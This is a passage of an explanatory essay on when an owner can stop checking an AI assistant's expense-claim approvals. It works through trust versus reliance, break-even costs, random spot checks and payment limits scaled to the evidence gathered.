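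The record is also only as reliable as the reviewer who marked it, and somebody would have to check the reviewer too. User acceptance seems to be especially weak evidence of reliability, since people in Jones and colleagues' experiments accepted advice from an adviser that was always wrong. A reliabilist could answer that acceptance counts only when it rests on checked results. The checking also doesn't have to go on forever. If the bank's records and the original receipts agree with the assistant, that is good evidence because they are unlikely to share its mistakes, whereas a second AI reviewer built on the same model might well share them.

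### Trusting and relying

Some philosophers think that nobody can trust a machine. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from reliance because someone we trust can betray us, not just disappoint us. If the assistant pays the wrong amount, the owner may be annoyed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed. On this view, even a perfect record could justify only reliance on the assistant.

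One reply is to define trust more broadly. *Verification Without Distrust* cites Lee and See, who define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty, and reliance as the decision to use the agent's output. The owner can trust the assistant in this sense while checking every claim, or rely on it without much trust because she has no time to check.

Baier's distinction between trust and reliance still matters for responsibility. An employee who approves a false claim can explain himself and be held to account, but if the assistant approves one, responsibility falls on the vendor, the reviewer or the owner, however many past successes the assistant has had. To decide whether to check the next claim, though, she only needs to justify reliance.

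### Whether to stop checking

Suppose a check costs $2 and catches every error, and a missed error costs $500. Checking then breaks even at an error rate of 2/500, or 0.4%. After 300 successes, the two estimates from earlier lead to opposite decisions:

| Error rate used | Expected loss per unchecked claim | Cost of a check | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/302 (Laplace's estimate) | $1.66 | $2 | Stop checking |
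| 1% (95% upper bound) | $5.00 | $2 | Keep checking |

If the owner believes the uniform prior behind Laplace's estimate and cares only about average cost, she should stop. But she would save only 34 cents per claim, and under the same prior there is a 30% chance that the true error rate is above 0.4%. If the rate is 1%, stopping would cost her $3 per claim.

She could also wait until the upper bound falls below the break-even rate, as *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends. She would need 448 more clean checks, for a total of 748. These would cost $896 but, by her own estimate, prevent about $742 in losses, so she would pay about $154 on average for much better evidence.

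Lijo also calculates that too much trust tends to waste more time than too little. In an example where finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are can lose 33.5 minutes per task, including the time spent dealing with missed errors later. A reviewer who thinks they are ten times more common loses only about seven minutes. In a small experiment, Lijo gave an AI reviewer an error rate that was a tenth of the true one. It checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The experiment tested one AI model, so people might react differently.

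### Spot checks keep the record growing

If the owner stops checking, her record stays at 300 checked claims, however many more the assistant processes. After another 1,000 claims without a complaint, she may feel that she has seen 1,300 successes, but some errors may have gone unreported. Employees who receive too little will probably complain, while those who receive too much may not. If only one error in ten gets reported, 1,000 claims without a complaint provide about as much evidence as 100 checked claims, and if no errors would be reported, they provide no evidence.

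Random spot checks avoid this. Every claim has the same chance of selection, so the sample reflects the current mix of claims, including kinds that have only just appeared. If reviewers chose the claims themselves, they might favour simple ones and make the assistant look better than it is. At 300 claims a month, the options compare as follows:

| Share checked | Monthly cost if the error rate is 1/302 | Monthly cost if it is 1% | Time to reach 748 clean checks |
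|---|---|---|---|
| All | $600 | $600 | 1.5 months |
| Half | $548 | $1,050 | 3 months |
| A tenth | $507 | $1,410 | 15 months |
| None | $497 | $1,500 | Never |

The costs include both checking and missed errors. If the error rate is 1/302, the most expensive option costs only about $100 a month more than the cheapest. If it is 1%, the difference is $900. The owner should therefore probably keep checking everything for another month and a half, then switch to checking a random tenth if she finds no errors.

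Checking only a tenth from the start also risks the system changing before the record is long enough. At the average rate for hosted models in Chauvin and colleagues' study, the chance of a change is 66% within 15 months but only about 10% within a month and a half.

### More autonomy, more evidence

Rabanser and colleagues propose that systems with more autonomy should have to be more reliable, since a person who reviews every output of a less autonomous system can catch its mistakes. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before letting an agent leave a trial, much as aircraft need certification before entering service. The studies of missed errors suggest some caution about relying on human review, because a reviewer who approves almost everything provides little protection.

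Rabanser and colleagues leave organisations to set their own levels, and the owner can calculate hers from her costs. With checks at $2 each, the evidence she needs depends on how much she lets the assistant pay without approval:

| Payment limit | Break-even error rate | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 4% | 74 |
| $200 | 1% | 299 |
| $500 | 0.4% | 748 |
| $5,000 | 0.04% | 7,488 |

Her 300 successes are just enough to let the assistant pay up to $200 by itself, provided they were all claims of that size. If only 200 were that size, the bound for small claims is 1.5%, and the limit should be about $133. She would still spot-check the small payments and have a person approve every larger one. If 100 claims a month are larger and the first 100 were all correct, she would need another six and a half months without an error to raise the limit to $500.
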